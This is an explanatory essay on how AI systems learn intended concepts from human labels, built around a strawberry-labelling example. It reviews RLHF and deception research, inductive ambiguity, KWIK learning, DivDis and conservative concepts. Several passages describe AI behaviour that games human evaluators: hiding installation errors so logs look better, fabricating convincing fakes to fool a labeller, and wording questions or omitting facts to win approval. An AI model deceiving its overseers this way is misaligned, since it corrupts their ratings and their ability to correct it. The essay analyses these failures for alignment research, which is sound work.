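G_obs(s) = the sum, over all possible runs s′, of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J is the average of G over the runs a policy produces, and J_obs is the average of G_obs over the same runs. Lang and colleagues show that if each situation always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects a policy that maximises J_obs, although the designer wanted to maximise J.

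They define two ways for this to go wrong. For each run, the overestimation error is how far the human's estimate lies above the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is how far it lies below. Compared with a truly optimal policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the human.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and it is really worse.

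If RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't maximise J_obs, then the selected policy must show at least one of the two. J_obs equals J plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy has a lower J but a higher J_obs than the truly optimal policy, so it must have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both.

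On Sally's errand, bringing her wax fruit that she mistakes for real would be deceptive inflation. Cutting open a real strawberry to prove it isn't wax would be overjustification if she wanted it whole.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computation on graphics cards. The human sees only a log. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, installing both is worth 11, and a failed CUDA installation is worth −4. The assistant can switch off the installation's error messages, and a failure hidden this way is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the human dislikes the concealment. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, and a human who sees that log assigns probability p_H to a hidden failure.

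Take r = 1, p_H = 0.5 and a 50% chance that CUDA installs successfully:

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is actually the best policy, but RLHF selects hiding them. The human scores a logged failure at −4 and a hidden one at 1 − p_H(5 + r), which is −2 here. RLHF favours hiding whenever p_H is less than 5/(5 + r), or about 83% when r is 1, so even a fairly suspicious human can reward concealment.

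More suspicion doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and p_H is 0.9. Stopping after the drivers is the best policy, with a true value of 1, but the human values it at −4.4 because they suspect a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects an attempt with full logging, which the human correctly values at −2.5 but which is worse than stopping.

Lang and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell the learner what the human can and can't see, using a simulated human in four small cases, two of them versions of the CUDA task. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The learner that had the human's exact beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case shown in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without error-hiding, so the human's choices reveal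 only an average of the values she gives to the two. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with error-hiding fits her choices perfectly, and no number of further comparisons would rule it out.

These results depend on a simplified model of the human, who forms beliefs about entire runs and chooses between them with probabilities set by a fixed formula. The researchers regard the formula as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. Their model also leaves out the possibility that the assistant tells the human what it did, which would give it another way to mislead her. The gap between J and J_obs does disappear, however, if the human knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. The researchers call that case unrealistic, and a labeller who knew the policy would have little need to look at the pedestal.

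### Crediting the label to what the labeller believed

If the labeller presses the button for a wax fruit because she thinks it is a strawberry, her press is still good evidence that she approves of strawberries, though not of wax. Lang and Forré (2025) build on this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They recall a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for their belief that the hand had grasped the ball could apply their approval to grasping.

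Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. A rating is then the sum of each feature's believed strength times how much the labeller values it. Suppose the labeller gives 10 to an object she believes is red and a real strawberry, and 1 to an object she believes is red but fake. Then she values redness at 1 and being a real strawberry at 9. If she mistakes a red wax fruit for a real strawberry and gives it a 10, the learner can work out that it deserves a 1. But if she believed that every red object was a strawberry, the learner couldn't tell from her ratings how to divide the 10 between the two features. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the labeller's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to cover the combinations of features that are possible in the environment.

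But the learner has to know which features the labeller believed were present and which really were. For the wax fruit, it must already have something that corresponds to "real strawberry". Lang and Forré suggest getting both sets of features from large pretrained models, assuming a linear map can translate such a model's internal representation into human features. The proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it. It would replace the problem of what the labels point to with the problem of finding a model's representation of a real strawberry.

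Other work changes what the evaluator sees, or when. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes people who see too little of the interaction from people who mispredict its later consequences. Sally might see a strawberry clearly, approve of it and then fall ill. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents against a monitor that reads the full record of their actions, while a separate verifier checks any deception the monitor reports. This reduced deception in the paper's tests, but the guarantees depend on the verifier being accurate enough. A record of actions would expose an agent that bought wax fruit. It would be less useful if the agent couldn't tell wax from fruit, or if nobody could interpret the steps it took to make the object.

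### Barring the labeller from the concept

Yudkowsky suggests a more direct repair. If the learner organises its causal model predictably enough for the designer to tell which parts represent the pedestal, the labeller and the button, she could instruct it to find a simple relation between the object and the label that doesn't pass through the labeller's mind or through pressure on the button, on the grounds that such routes are too complicated or too far downstream. He also mentions having the learner stay close to the training examples and ask the designer which concept she meant, though both raise further issues.

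He expects the learner to find another way to express the barred concept, because that concept still predicts the labels better. A learner might obey the ban by using only properties of the object on the pedestal, but make those properties very elaborate. For example, it might accept objects whose gloss, colour and seed spacing fall within certain limits, where the limits happen to mark what a human eye can't distinguish from a strawberry at two metres. This rule never mentions the labeller, but it contains a model of her eyesight, so a good plastic strawberry satisfies it.

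Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to administer heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every psychoactive drug it might administer, so it plans to pay humans to administer heroin instead. Each time, the AI moves to the most similar option that the penalty doesn't cover. According to the essay, this is likely when three conditions hold: the system searches for whatever best meets some criterion, the space of options is too rich for anyone to list every option similar to the banned one, and the designer hasn't specified exactly what she wants. A ban on the centre square works in tic-tac-toe because one can check that no other move amounts to playing the centre.

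The possible concepts for sorting objects seem more like the range of possible drugs than the squares of a tic-tac-toe board, which can all be listed. A cap on complexity excludes some of these concepts but may still admit wrong ones. Suppose, in the example with 100,000 labels, that the designer allows S + 500 bits, where S is the length of the strawberry concept. The full model of the labeller takes S + 2,000 bits, so the cap excludes it. But the cap would allow the strawberry concept plus a 300-bit rule that captured the labeller's most common kind of mistake. That rule would predict half of the labeller's errors and save about 3,500 bits. The designer could exclude it by lowering the cap to S, but she would need to know S, which is hard to measure when nobody can write down the concept.

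Christiano, commenting on the Arbital essay, agreed that maximising a goal with ad hoc exceptions "looks totally doomed". He took this as a reason not to build systems that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal, and thought reasonable researchers would mostly be exploring other designs anyway. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's alternatives would also turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the details. For the strawberry, the disagreement is about how hard the system searches for a better fit, because a learner that settles for a decent strawberry concept has no particular tendency to find the loophole in the ban.

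Yudkowsky doesn't think the repair is hopeless. An algorithm might detect when its description of the object starts to include facts that belong in its description of the labeller. Strong regularisation, a built-in penalty on certain kinds of complexity, might keep everything about the labeller in the part of the model that represents her. The designer might wait until the agent has learned the strawberry concept well enough and then forbid the concept to grow more complex, so that the designer wouldn't need to know S in advance. Or the causal model might be coarse enough that adding a theory of human eyesight to the description of the strawberry would show up during monitoring.

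He also describes a toy experiment to test such ideas. A simulated labeller makes mistakes in regular patterns, and the agent has actions that press the button directly. Some of the patterns, and some of the ways to reach the button, appear only after training, to imitate an agent gaining new abilities. This delay is the important part of the design, because it tests whether a learner still pursues the strawberry once it can understand the labeller, which is harder than doing so beforehand.

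## Several concepts that fit the same examples

Even labels with no mistakes leave the agent with more than one concept to choose from. Suppose a labeller has correctly labelled some ripe strawberries and some bananas. "Strawberry", "red thing" and "strawberry-shaped thing" all fit her labels, but only the second includes a tomato, and only the last two include a red plastic strawberry. This problem, where several concepts fit all the examples but differ on new cases, is called inductive ambiguity.

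Fitting the labelled examples can never be enough to remove the ambiguity. If 20 objects remain unlabelled, there are 2^20 (about a million) ways to label them, and all are compatible with the existing labels. A learner that reaches any conclusion about the 20 must prefer some concepts to others before it sees the examples.

### What pointing leaves open

Ludwig Wittgenstein described this problem in section 28 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he imagines someone defining "two" by pointing at a pair of nuts. The listener might take "two" to be the name of that particular pair. Similarly, a listener who is taught a person's name by pointing might take it to be the word for a colour or a compass direction. The teacher can say "this *number* is called two", which works if the listener already knows what numbers are. He shows that pointing can teach a word, but only to a learner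 who already has some relevant knowledge.

W. V. Quine's example in *Word and Object* (1960) is more radical. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". More pointing won't help, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts. Quine claims that even all the evidence of what people say and when they say it doesn't settle what their words refer to. This isn't a problem for Sally, because an agent that brings her a complete set of undetached strawberry parts has brought her a strawberry.

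Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is the one that could leave her with a plastic strawberry. He defines "grue" to apply to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. Similarly, let "waxberry" cover strawberries examined before training ends and wax fruit examined afterwards. The training labels fit "waxberry" as well as they fit "strawberry". Whether "waxberry" seems needlessly complicated depends on the vocabulary. If "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" were the basic words, the definition of "green" would have to mention t. The puzzle shows that no rule based only on the logical form of the evidence can choose between the concepts, but it doesn't show that a real learner would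 ever choose "waxberry".

Children don't consider every possibility. In *Children's Sensitivity to Constraints on Word Meaning* (1984), Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson showed four- and five-year-olds a picture of, for example, a cow, and asked them to match it with a picture of either a pig or milk. When the cow had no name, the children picked the thing of the same kind about 25% of the time. When the experimenter gave the cow a made-up name and asked for another one, they did so about 65% of the time. Apparently they expect a new noun to cover things of the same kind rather than things that go together. That expectation would rule out "strawberry or cream" as a meaning of "strawberry". It does less to rule out "strawberry or plastic strawberry", since the two look alike.

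### The tank classifier

In the standard story about inductive ambiguity in machine learning, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network does very well, but then someone notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and the ones without on cloudy days, and that the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some the network separates tanks from empty forest, in others American tanks from Russian ones, and in one real tanks from plywood cutouts. Depending on the version, the network tells the photographs apart by the weather, the time of day or the way the film was developed. The story likely began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about research whose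 training photographs were in fact chosen to avoid the problem. *Detecting Tanks*, an earlier attempt to trace the story, ruled out one promising dataset because a printed version of the story predates it.

The failure itself is real. Taylor and colleagues repeat the tank story, but they also report a case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory learned to identify bugs on microscope slides with surprising accuracy, but it was going by the size of the bubbles, which differed because his group had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) cite a medical case in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. It then does worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

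A person who looked at the tank photographs might have noticed both patterns and asked which one mattered. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* proposes that an AI should do the same, and warns that this differs from asking about borderline cases. If the network has already settled on brightness, it might look for the exact boundary by showing the user meaningless fields of pixels at medium brightness. The confused user answers "not a tank" each time. The network then classifies only very bright pictures as tanks, so its questions have made the wrong concept more precise. *Reliable prediction* describes a similar tendency in active learning, where the learner chooses which examples a person should label and may ask about weird cases instead of informative ones. One partial remedy is to draw the questions from a realistic model of what people ask.

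Arbital lists several ways to look for a second concept. A learner could generate random instances of the concept it has and check whether they differ from the real positive examples. If it had learned only brightness, the pictures it generated would obviously differ from the tank photographs. Or the designer could block the learned concept and see whether training finds another.

### Learning with permission to say "I don't know"

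Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, give a precise version of noticing and asking, called KWIK learning. The learner starts with a set H of possible concepts, one of which is correct. It sees objects one at a time, and for each it must either answer or say "I don't know" and receive the true label. A single wrong answer counts as failure, and there must be a limit on how often the learner says "I don't know".

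If H is finite and the labels are always right, a simple method works. The learner keeps every concept that fits the labels so far. If they all give a new object the same label, the learner outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", gets the correct label and discards the concepts that the label contradicts.

Suppose H contains four concepts, all of which fit the original strawberries and bananas:

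| New object | Red thing | Strawberry-shaped thing | Red strawberry | Strawberry | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe strawberry | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tomato | yes | no | no | no | no |
| White strawberry | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Plastic strawberry | no | yes | no | no | no |

The ripe strawberry fits all four concepts, so the learner says yes without asking. It asks about the tomato and discards "red thing". It asks about the white strawberry and discards "red strawberry". It asks about the plastic strawberry, which here is unpainted and white, and discards "strawberry-shaped thing". Only "strawberry" is left, so it never has to ask again.

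The learner asked three times, the most it could have. It says "I don't know" only when at least two remaining concepts disagree, so each label it then receives rules out at least one of them. No label rules out the correct concept, so a learner that starts with |H| concepts can ask at most |H| − 1 times.

This limit holds for objects in any order, even if an adversary picks them. That matters because an agent's actions affect what it encounters. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets learning about the classifier and disguising their tanks. Any guarantee that assumed new photographs would resemble the old ones would then fail. An agent that can make plastic strawberries can change the mix of objects in much the same way.

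A learner may still need to ask a great many questions. Li and colleagues consider concepts that require some list of yes-or-no properties, as "red, edible and grown on a plant" does. With n possible properties, a learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and it will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner has to ask instead of guessing, and may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 properties, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions. Inconsistent labels also increase the number of questions. If a labeller says yes to some odd-looking fruit only part of the time, estimating that proportion to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes 738 questions by Li and colleagues' formula.

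A more serious problem is that the method assumes the correct concept is in H. If "strawberry" is removed from the table, the only concept left after the tomato and the white strawberry is "strawberry-shaped thing". The learner then accepts the plastic strawberry without asking, and it never discovers the mistake because it has no other concept that would classify the object differently. MIRI's talk on the subject points out that a learner's hypotheses have to fit in its head, and the universe is too big to fit. Taylor and colleagues mention a variant that tolerates some missing concepts, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of properties, even for very simple kinds of concept.

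### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian learner assigns each concept a probability instead of keeping or discarding it. Taylor and colleagues describe a tank classifier with a variable L for how much the light level matters. If the training photographs leave L uncertain, the classifier will be uncertain about a tank on a cloudy day and can query a person. But someone has to make sure the classifier has a variable like L, which Taylor and colleagues say is quite difficult in practice. For Sally's strawberry, the corresponding variable would be how much it matters that the fruit grew on a plant.

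They also suggest doing without a list of hypotheses. The system would have a joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, and the assumption that one hypothesis is exactly right would become a weaker one called a grain of truth. MIRI's talk states it as a formula. Let Q be the system's prior over ways of labelling objects, and P an unknown prior that would have been the right one to start from. For every labelling f and some fixed number k:

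Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

If P assigns the strawberry concept a probability of 0.2 and k is 1,000, Q must assign it at least 0.0002. Q also assigns any sequence of labels at least 1/k of the probability that P does, so Q's total log loss is at most log₂ k bits more than P's, however long the sequence is. For k = 1,000, that is about 10 bits.

The system could lose all 10 bits on a single object. It could give a probability of 0.999 to the plastic strawberry being acceptable when P would have been almost certain that it wasn't. A system with a good total score can therefore still make one confident and serious mistake, which is enough to cause a failure if the agent acts on its first confident answer. The talk reported promising early results on avoiding catastrophic behaviour in some settings, but described the work as unfinished. Reasoning with the full joint distribution is also intractable, so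 a real system would have to approximate it.

### Training classifiers to disagree

An ordinary neural network learns one concept, and its output doesn't show whether others fit the same examples. Lee and colleagues make the network produce those alternatives too. In their running example, all the training photographs of cows have grass in the background and all the camels stand on sand. A classifier could label these photographs perfectly using either the animal or the background. A single label for a photograph of a cow in the desert would show which concept is right.

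Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head must label the training photographs correctly. On a second set of photographs without labels, training also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a head that reversed another's answers and so relied on the same feature. The system then selects the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right.

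Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds, which they altered so that every bird in training appeared against its usual background. They measured accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, while a pair of independently trained networks reached 36.0% with the same procedure for choosing between them. With 4 labels, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128. In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle in training. DivDis scored over 75%, existing methods did no better than chance, and one label was enough to choose the right head. On a version of the face dataset CelebA, however, DivDis got 55.0%, while a rival tuned with extra information got 81.1%.

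The results depend heavily on the unlabelled photographs. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of photographs was wrong. DivDis does best when the right and wrong concepts agree on half of them, while a competing method does best when they agree on none. If the concepts agree on all of them, both methods fall to chance, because no photograph distinguishes the concepts. Training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. A designer who wants a head that rejects plastic strawberries therefore needs some plastic strawberries among the unlabelled objects, and sensors that can tell them apart from real ones.

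Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher at the company Aligned AI, works on a broader programme called concept extrapolation. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues explain it in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) using the concept of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay always occurred together. Heart surgery made it possible to stop a heart without the other two following, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. An AI should notice when features that used to occur together no longer do, and extend the concept while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

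Any image has a huge number of features that occur together in some examples but could vary separately in others. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes images with one handwritten zero above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could also distinguish the zeros from the ones. The learner can use unlabelled data to find which division is useful. For example, if it is given images with a zero above a one, it should treat "top digit" and "bottom digit" as separate concepts.

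Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to an agent that acts. In the video game CoinRun, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
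| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Extrapolating agent that pursues both goals | 65.42% |
| Extrapolating agent told which goal is right | 71.70% |

The extrapolating agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and produced two candidate reward functions. It could then show a person one image typical of each, and the person's choice supplied one bit of information. The company tested its own proprietary algorithm, so the result needs outside confirmation. A simpler solution in this case is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to pursue it wherever it was. This only works if the designer already knows what to vary.

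An agent that pursues both goals may not need to ask which one the designer meant. If it can't tell whether the designer meant "strawberry" or "looks like a strawberry", it can get a real, ripe strawberry, which satisfies both. With equal weight on the two concepts, a shopping trip that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.9, while a plastic strawberry scores at most 0.5. The plastic strawberry can score higher only if "strawberry" has less than about a tenth of the weight.

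### Do language models notice and ask?

A language model can ask "which did you mean?", which the classifiers above can't, but it may not see the need to. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) gave models 20 labelled uses of a made-up word, "bnik", and asked whether it applied to a new case. In one example, Alice had 10 of 15 apples, and that counted as bnik. The model Qwen2-72B was right 90% of the time when the concept needed one logical or arithmetical operation and 74% when it needed five. These models are biased toward simple concepts, as people are, which helps when the speaker meant something simple. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can learn.

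*QuestBench* (2025), by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, tests the choice of question more directly. Each problem lacks one fact, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. Leading models of the time did well on school mathematics but got only 40–50% on the logic and planning problems. They sometimes picked the wrong question for problems they could solve when given all the facts. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) found that coding agents had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, but did much better when they asked questions and got answers. Sally's errand is easier in one respect, because "Do you want a real one?" is an obvious question, and a model that has read about wax fruit hardly needs to ask it.

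A commenter on Arbital's essay expected that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two rival classifications, so the difficulty would lie in getting the system to act on the answer. The reply was that a system can't rely on the concepts of a "user" or what the user "wants" while it is still learning them from examples. Designers could use earlier lessons to guide later ones, but they would have to think hard about how far to trust the earliest.

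### When the test case is an imitation

All these methods assume that the label is right when the learner asks. Suppose the agent is deciding between R, "a real strawberry", and A, "looks like a strawberry to the labeller". The two disagree about a convincing plastic strawberry, so the agent makes one and puts it in front of her. She takes it for a real one and says yes. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

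P(R | yes) / P(A | yes) = [P(R) / P(A)] × [P(yes | R) / P(yes | A)]

Suppose the agent starts 90% sure of R, so the odds are 9 to 1. It assumes the labeller makes mistakes 5% of the time, so P(yes | R) is 0.05, while P(yes | A) is 1. After the labeller says yes to one plastic strawberry, the odds are 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 to 1, and the probability of R drops to 31%. After a yes to a second plastic strawberry, it is about 2%. A KWIK learner would do even worse, because it assumes the labeller makes no mistakes and would discard R after the first yes.

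The agent's arithmetic is correct, but the 5% error rate it assumes for the labeller is wrong for this object. She may mislabel one object in twenty on average, but nearly every fake designed to fool her. Choosing the queries well makes her errors more frequent. DivDis selects the cases on which its heads disagree most, and if one head has learned "real" and another "looks real", those cases are the best imitations the agent can find or make.

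An agent that understood this would use a better estimate of P(yes | R). If it expects her to be fooled 98% of the time, that probability is 0.98, and her yes only lowers the probability of R from 90% to 89.8%. The experiment no longer misleads the agent, but it provides almost no evidence about R.

Telling her the truth about the object works much better. Suppose the agent says, "This one is plastic. Does it count?" If she meant R, she will say no about 98% of the time. If she only wanted something that looks right, she might say no 5% of the time. A no multiplies the odds of R by 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, which raises its probability above 99%. The agent doesn't need to make the plastic strawberry, since it can ask about a hypothetical one.

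Describing the object in words has its own weaknesses. The agent has to know that plastic is the relevant difference and be able to express it, which is hard if its internal concept doesn't match any human word. The agent also chooses what to mention, so it can leave out the plastic. If it asked Sally, "Would a sweet-smelling, bright red one with perfect seeds be all right?", she would probably say yes, though the description accurately fits some plastic strawberries. For objects stranger than plastic fruit, the labeller may not understand the description well enough to give a considered answer.

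Giving her several ways to examine the object makes up for some of this. She could see it cut open, hold it, smell it and watch a recording of how the agent made it. As with extra sensors, these checks help less against an imitation built to pass all of them. The recording is probably more useful than the other checks combined, because it would reveal that an object with a flawless surface came from a mould, provided the agent shows the recording honestly.

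The labelling process makes the concept "whatever she says yes to" available to any agent that can predict her. None of her answers, in words or otherwise, can count against this concept. It predicts her no to the plastic strawberry as well as R does. An agent that pursued it would also ask questions, but would word them to get a yes.

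## Narrow concepts that stay close to the examples

An agent that can't tell which concept the designer meant can ask her, or it can stick to things that closely resemble the ones she has already approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a conservative concept as one that is simple, fits the examples and accepts as few other things as possible.

The essay uses a guessing game. You ask someone about seven numbers, and they tell you that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to their concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit these answers:

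| Rule | Numbers it accepts, from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Odd | 50 |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

"Odd" is the simplest rule, but outside this range it also includes −1 and 9^999, which have little else in common with the examples. The bare list is the narrowest rule, but it excludes everything new. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has scanned 10,000 screwdrivers. With the narrowest possible concept, it couldn't make another screwdriver, because it can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan. The two middle rules are more useful, and choosing between them means deciding how much extra complexity to accept for a narrower boundary. Taylor and colleagues aren't sure there is a single natural answer.

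### Why the simplest concept is dangerous

Most of the things a simple concept accepts never come up in training, so they do no harm until an agent searches for things that fit the concept. Arbital gives the example of an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as good outcomes. The simplest concept that separates these faces from the other training examples might require little more than a curved shape. An AI that maximized the number of instances could then turn all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. This could happen even if the AI had a causal goal and ignored pictures of faces.

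The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Taylor and colleagues quote, says that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values. A rule that defines a strawberry by its colour, shape and seeds doesn't restrict its size or material, so the easiest way to satisfy the rule may be to make a plastic bead.

A conservative AI would aim for smiles on people who felt pleasure. It might still produce them by giving people heroin, so Arbital presents conservatism as one safeguard among several.

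In the burrito problem, an AI has to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. It has seen five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things contained botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that fits the examples may not exclude it. The designer could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the AI might still allow ricin, and if she adds ricin too, it might allow radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, she doesn't need to list the poisons, because the five good burritos contained none and a burrito with any poison is unlike them. This works only if the AI draws its boundary around the burritos themselves and not their appearance, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

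Commenters on the essay asked whether this is just a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. One of them suggested minimising roughly this:

100 × false-positive rate + false-negative rate + penalty for complexity

"Odd" and "prime from 3 to 19" both make no mistakes on the seven answers, so their error terms are zero and the complexity penalty selects "odd", the simpler concept. Yudkowsky replied that the AI has to stay very close to the examples because they may be ambiguous in ways the designer doesn't know about. A conservative learner therefore needs a penalty on how much a concept accepts, including things nobody has labelled.

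The same idea applies to the agent's methods. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building a nanomachine to assemble the burrito, because people usually make burritos by cooking. In a game where it has only seen human players walk, it would make its character walk even if the character could fly. When an unusual step has advantages, it can flag the step for a person to check. For Sally's errand, conservative planning might help more than a conservative concept, because an agent that picks fruit from a plant will rarely bring her wax, even if wax fruit would have fit its concept.

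### The size principle

How strongly should examples favour a narrow concept? The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, derived an answer by assuming that the examples are random draws from the concept. If a concept h contains |h| things, each draw has a probability of 1/|h| of producing any particular one. For n independent examples:

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n if h contains all of them, and 0 otherwise

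When two concepts both fit the examples, the size principle favours the narrower one. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100, and 24 of them are prime. If the concept were "odd", four primes in a row would be something of a coincidence. Four such examples favour "odd prime" over "odd" by (50/24)^4, or about 19 to 1, and eight would favour it by about 355 to 1.

The formula alone would always favour the bare list, which makes the four examples about 9 times as probable as "prime from 3 to 19" does. The prior, the probability a learner gives each concept before seeing any examples, counteracts this. If the learner gives such an arbitrary list a hundredth of the prior probability it gives the prime rule, it still prefers the prime rule by about 11 to 1. The learner judges a new object by adding up the probabilities of all the concepts that contain it.

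People also seem to keep a concept close to the examples, but only after seeing more than one. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people numbers from an unknown concept and asked which others belonged to it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and almost nothing else. After seeing only 16, they considered many numbers possible, with a slight preference for similar ones. Tenenbaum's Bayesian model accounted for 91% of the variation in their answers, while a rule of always taking the narrowest concept accounted for 47%.

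Some language models have been less flexible. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of task to OpenAI's o1-mini. When it saw a single number, it accepted almost no others, but when it saw four, its answers came closer to the Bayesian model's. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) found that the effect depends on the prompt, and that GPT-4o's answers in the number game were very close to people's when the prompt first brought out the possible concepts. Both models are old now, but the results suggest that the breadth of a model's concept can depend on the prompt.

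### When the examples aren't random draws

The 19-to-1 advantage exists only if the concept determined which examples the learner saw. In Arbital's game, you chose the numbers yourself. Tenenbaum points out that the size principle doesn't apply when the learner or chance picks the objects for a teacher to label. Every concept that fits the labels then explains them equally well, and only the prior distinguishes between them.

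Suppose a learner gives equal prior probability to "odd", "odd from 3 to 19" and "prime from 3 to 19", and a hundredth as much to the bare list. Its probability that a new number belongs to the concept is then:

| New number | Examples drawn from the concept | Learner chose what to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93.6% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| 21 | 0.03% | 33.2% |

When a presenter puts assorted objects on a pedestal and a labeller judges them, the labels don't favour a narrow concept. Photographs chosen because they show strawberries do, but they may come from a biased selection. If 2% of all strawberries were white, 200 strawberries drawn at random that all turned out to be red would favour "red strawberry" over "strawberry" by about 57 to 1. But 200 photographs from a supermarket that stocks only red varieties would also show only red strawberries, and would wrongly teach the agent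 that white ones don't count. Photographs that all show the same punnet are even worse, because the formula would count them as 200 separate pieces of evidence.

### Measuring how unnatural an object is

In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor rejected a version of this approach that looks for a simple set of good burritos and treats the examples as uniform draws from it. She considered the assumption of uniform draws too strong. The approach also favours very orderly objects, because atoms can be arranged in relatively few orderly ways and adding such objects barely enlarges the concept. When a commenter suggested choosing burritos with little information content, she replied that these would be small, cold and crystalline.

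In her proposal, a system studies files that record the position of every atom in some good burritos. It learns a probability distribution b over possible burritos, using an idealised method that no real computer could run. A nanofactory then has to print a new one, but it can print only the burritos in some feasible set F. Drawing at random from b, restricted to F, could be dangerous. If every printable burrito contained harmful nanomachines, the factory would certainly print one of those. Taylor therefore measures how unlikely it was that a natural burrito would be printable:

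bits of unnaturalness = −log₂ P(a burrito drawn from b is in F)

If one natural burrito in eight is printable, the result is 3 bits. If one in a million is, it is about 20 bits. For any other way f of choosing burritos, the measure is the largest value of log₂(f(x)/b(x)) over all burritos x. With k bits, no burrito is more than 2^k times as likely as it was under b. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that:

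expected cost under f ≤ 2^k × expected cost under b

Suppose one natural strawberry in a million would poison Sally. At 3 bits, the agent's strawberry has at most an eight-in-a-million chance of poisoning her. At 20 bits, the upper limit is above 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. Taylor thought a one-in-a-million burrito was still unlikely to be dangerous, but that is a judgement about burritos and doesn't follow from the inequality.

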